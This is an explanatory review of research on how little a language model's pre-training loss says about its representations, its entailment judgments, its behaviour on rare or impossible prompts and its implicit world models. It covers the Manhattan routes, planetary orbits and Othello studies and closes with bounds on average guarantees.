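Experiments with a known irreducible loss show how much a representation can vary at a given excess loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the true probabilities. They trained masked language models, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. On text from a random grammar, they trained linear classifiers to identify the grammatical category at certain positions in the parse tree.

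They compared a normally trained transformer of 235 million parameters with one trained on a second objective as well, which was meant to worsen its performance on such tasks without raising the loss. As a third model, they used a lookup table of the true probabilities, with those probabilities as its features.

| Model | Excess loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.008 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
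| Training with the spoiling objective | 0.010 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 0 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but has the worst features for these tasks. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, because a task that the lookup table can't solve isn't natural in their sense, so τ is large and the bound is weak. But it shows that accurate probabilities can't fully explain why a model's features are useful.

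This result also does not contradict linear identifiability, which would require equal accuracy from two diverse models if their predictions were exactly equal. These models' predictions are only nearly equal. The classifiers also used the representations of every token in the text, while the training loss constrains only the prediction at the hidden token.

Two other comparisons had similar results. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off. Larger models' features also gave higher accuracy than smaller models' features at almost the same loss, by 6.9 percentage points on text from the grammar and by 2.0 on text that another language model had written.

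Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the flatness of the loss around a solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Even at the lowest possible loss, the weights keep moving during training, because the hidden tokens remain partly unpredictable and each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. They prove that, with a small learning rate, this noise moves the weights towards flatter solutions with the same loss. The curvature of the loss was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the spoiled one, whose accuracy on a third task was 5.5 points lower. For a simple language of brackets, they also prove that the flattest solution is the one with the useful features. In the other experiments, flatness only correlates with accuracy, so the cause could be something else.

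### Reading entailment off sentence probabilities

Some conclusions need exact probabilities. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* shows how one could detect entailment from the exact probabilities of texts alone, given assumptions about how people choose what to write.

The simplest case is a speaker who picks sentences at random from those they believe. After "I have two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because both must be true. "One is orange" is less likely, because it is false for some people with two cats. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if the text xy is exactly as probable as the text xx.

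Real people don't talk at random. The main theorem therefore assumes Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it and gain nothing from repetition. For them the condition becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares the probability of continuing with y to that of stopping. On the right, y follows itself and so adds no information. If x entails y, then y adds no information on the left either, and the two sides are equal. The difference between their logarithms serves as a score, which is zero under entailment. According to a later erratum, the score can also be zero when y almost contradicts x, so the converse holds only if such pairs are set aside.

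The score depends on p(yy), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row, and the training loss hardly constrains this probability. Suppose a sentence follows itself once in a million times, and a model's estimate is ten times too low. The error adds about 1.4 millionths of a nat per sentence to the excess loss but changes the score by 2.3. The paper therefore predicted that ordinary training would not produce models from which one could reliably infer entailment.

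Counting sentences in a corpus would not work either. The paper estimates that this would take a corpus of about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, and one 10 million times as large for ten-word sentences. The test worked to some extent in a toy language with only three possible states of the world. With simple models trained on up to 10 million texts, entailed pairs scored much closer to zero than other pairs.

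### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on GPT-2, OPT, Llama and related models of up to 70 billion parameters, using four standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailed pairs from the others well above chance, though far from perfectly. However, entailed pairs had higher scores, whereas in theory they should have lower ones because a cooperative speaker avoids saying what is already implied.

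Models with a lower loss on web text separated the pairs better, always in the reversed direction, and the effect remained when the researchers removed contradictory pairs. They also fitted a classifier to the four log probabilities in the score, and the signs of its weights matched the reversed test. The classifier gave less weight to the terms with the repeated sentence, perhaps because transformers tend to copy earlier text and so overestimate p(yy).

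On artificial sentence pairs that isolate one construction, the reversed test worked better for quantifiers, as in "all of the crops failed" and "some of the crops failed", but the original test worked better for "and" and "or".

Merrill and colleagues suspect that the assumption about speakers is at fault. They searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the preceding five sentences entail, and found that between 1 in 400 and 1 in 50 sentences qualified, depending on the source. They roughly calculate that the rate for Gricean speakers would be below 1 in 20,000. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions.

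Repetition doesn't seem to explain the reversal. If people repeat themselves in case a listener misses something, a modified test that states x several times should work in the original direction, but it was also reversed. Merrill and colleagues therefore favour explanation as the cause. A good argument x makes its conclusion y easier to process, which adds a term to the score that can outweigh the effect of redundancy. They call this account preliminary because it doesn't yet predict which constructions follow which direction.

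Errors in the models' probabilities might also cause the reversal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of excess loss from that of a wrong theory of speakers. The remaining result is a statistical association between meaning and probability, which is much weaker than the exact criterion in the theorem.

### Prompts that the training distribution excludes

Even a model with no excess loss can respond in any way to impossible texts. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, illustrate this with a language defined by two rules. Each sentence has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all its a's come before its b's. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still complete it so that the first rule holds, and they call this rule extrapolation.

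Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on this language, with 20 seeds, and gave it eight-letter prompts that break the second rule. Its completions satisfied the first rule in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with none before training. They then trained two more models with an extra objective, which rewarded such completions in one model and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same test loss but differed greatly in how often they extrapolated the first rule. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7 per cent, which the researchers attribute to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others.

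Few prompts have zero probability in real text, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider prompts that are very rare. Their example is in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Earlier work had proved that an exact model of a certain kind of text can do this. Reizinger and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 and any sufficiently long prompt, there is another model that has a KL divergence of at most ε from the exact one but gives the wrong answer. This model is identical to the exact one except that the probabilities of the two most likely answers after such prompts are swapped.

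The excess loss is small because long prompts of a specific form are rare. If one text in a million contains such a prompt, exchanging probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 adds an average of 1.8 millionths of a nat per text. The construction is artificial, and real models do learn in context, even small ones whose loss is well above the minimum. The proof shows that an explanation of in-context learning has to refer to more than a low loss, but it doesn't predict that real models will fail at it.

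The paper's third case is fine-tuning. Two networks with different weights can respond differently to further training even if they compute the same function, because each training step depends on the weights. The paper reports no experiment of its own on this case and relies on earlier results, including those of Liu and colleagues.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

A model can also make almost no visible errors and still lack the structure behind the data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study sequences that follow the rules of a finite automaton, a set of states that each determine which tokens can come next and which state each token leads to. They prove that if a model allows exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence, it has recovered the rules completely.

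But a model can be almost right without keeping track of the game. In their example, two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's excess loss is exactly zero until the first column fills up.

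Their main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after the map's distances were altered, and one on random walks. They then applied two new tests. The compression test takes two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that have reached different places and checks whether the model's allowed continuations differ in the right ways.

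| Training data | Valid next turns | Location read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors at that rate don't explain the false streets in the model's map.

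Two routes pass the compression test only if the model allows exactly the same continuations after both, where a turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1 per cent. The model can therefore fail because a single turn is just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes would exclude many legal turns, which may account for part of the low distinction scores. The altered distances and the shortest-route objection do not apply to the random-walk model, which still failed the compression test half the time.

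The difference affects performance when routes include detours. The researchers occasionally replaced a model's chosen turn with the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability. For the model trained on altered distances, replacing 1 per cent of turns lowered the share of valid routes from 96 to 64 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent lowered it to 4 per cent. The random-walk model, whose training data included many odd routes, was far more robust. We would expect this if a low loss constrains predictions only in contexts like those in the training data.

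A sequel by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tests how a model adapts to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor. A search for a formula that fitted them produced laws unlike Newton's, and different samples of data gave different laws. Learning to predict orbits accurately hadn't given the model a general tendency to use Newtonian mechanics.

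In the board game Othello, their models tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, even when the boards differed. Perfect training wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If players choose at random among legal moves, two such positions have the same next-token distribution. Under the diversity condition, a model that makes the same predictions in two contexts must also give them the same embedding, so the last layer of a perfect predictor could not distinguish the two boards. Earlier layers could, but predicting the next token at that point doesn't require them to.

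### Averages, ratios and rare contexts

Let h be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the context and the next token, such as whether the token is a verb. In contexts drawn from the training distribution, its average under the model's predictions differs from its true average by at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

where ε is the excess loss. This needs no assumption about the architecture, the diversity of the data or how the model represents text. The theorem about classification is of the same kind, with B and γ accounting for larger weights and a different mix of texts.

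The guarantee fails for quantities without such a limit, such as the log ratios in the entailment test. It also weakens as contexts become rarer. If a kind of text makes up a share s of the training distribution, the excess loss within it can be as high as ε/s. With an average excess loss of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee for any kind of text with a share of 1 per cent or less, which could include legal contracts, chess games or prompts with worked examples.

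For prompts that never occur, the share is zero, so the loss doesn't constrain the predictions. Any conclusion about them requires either an assumption about how the architecture and training method extend predictions to such prompts or a direct test of the behaviour.
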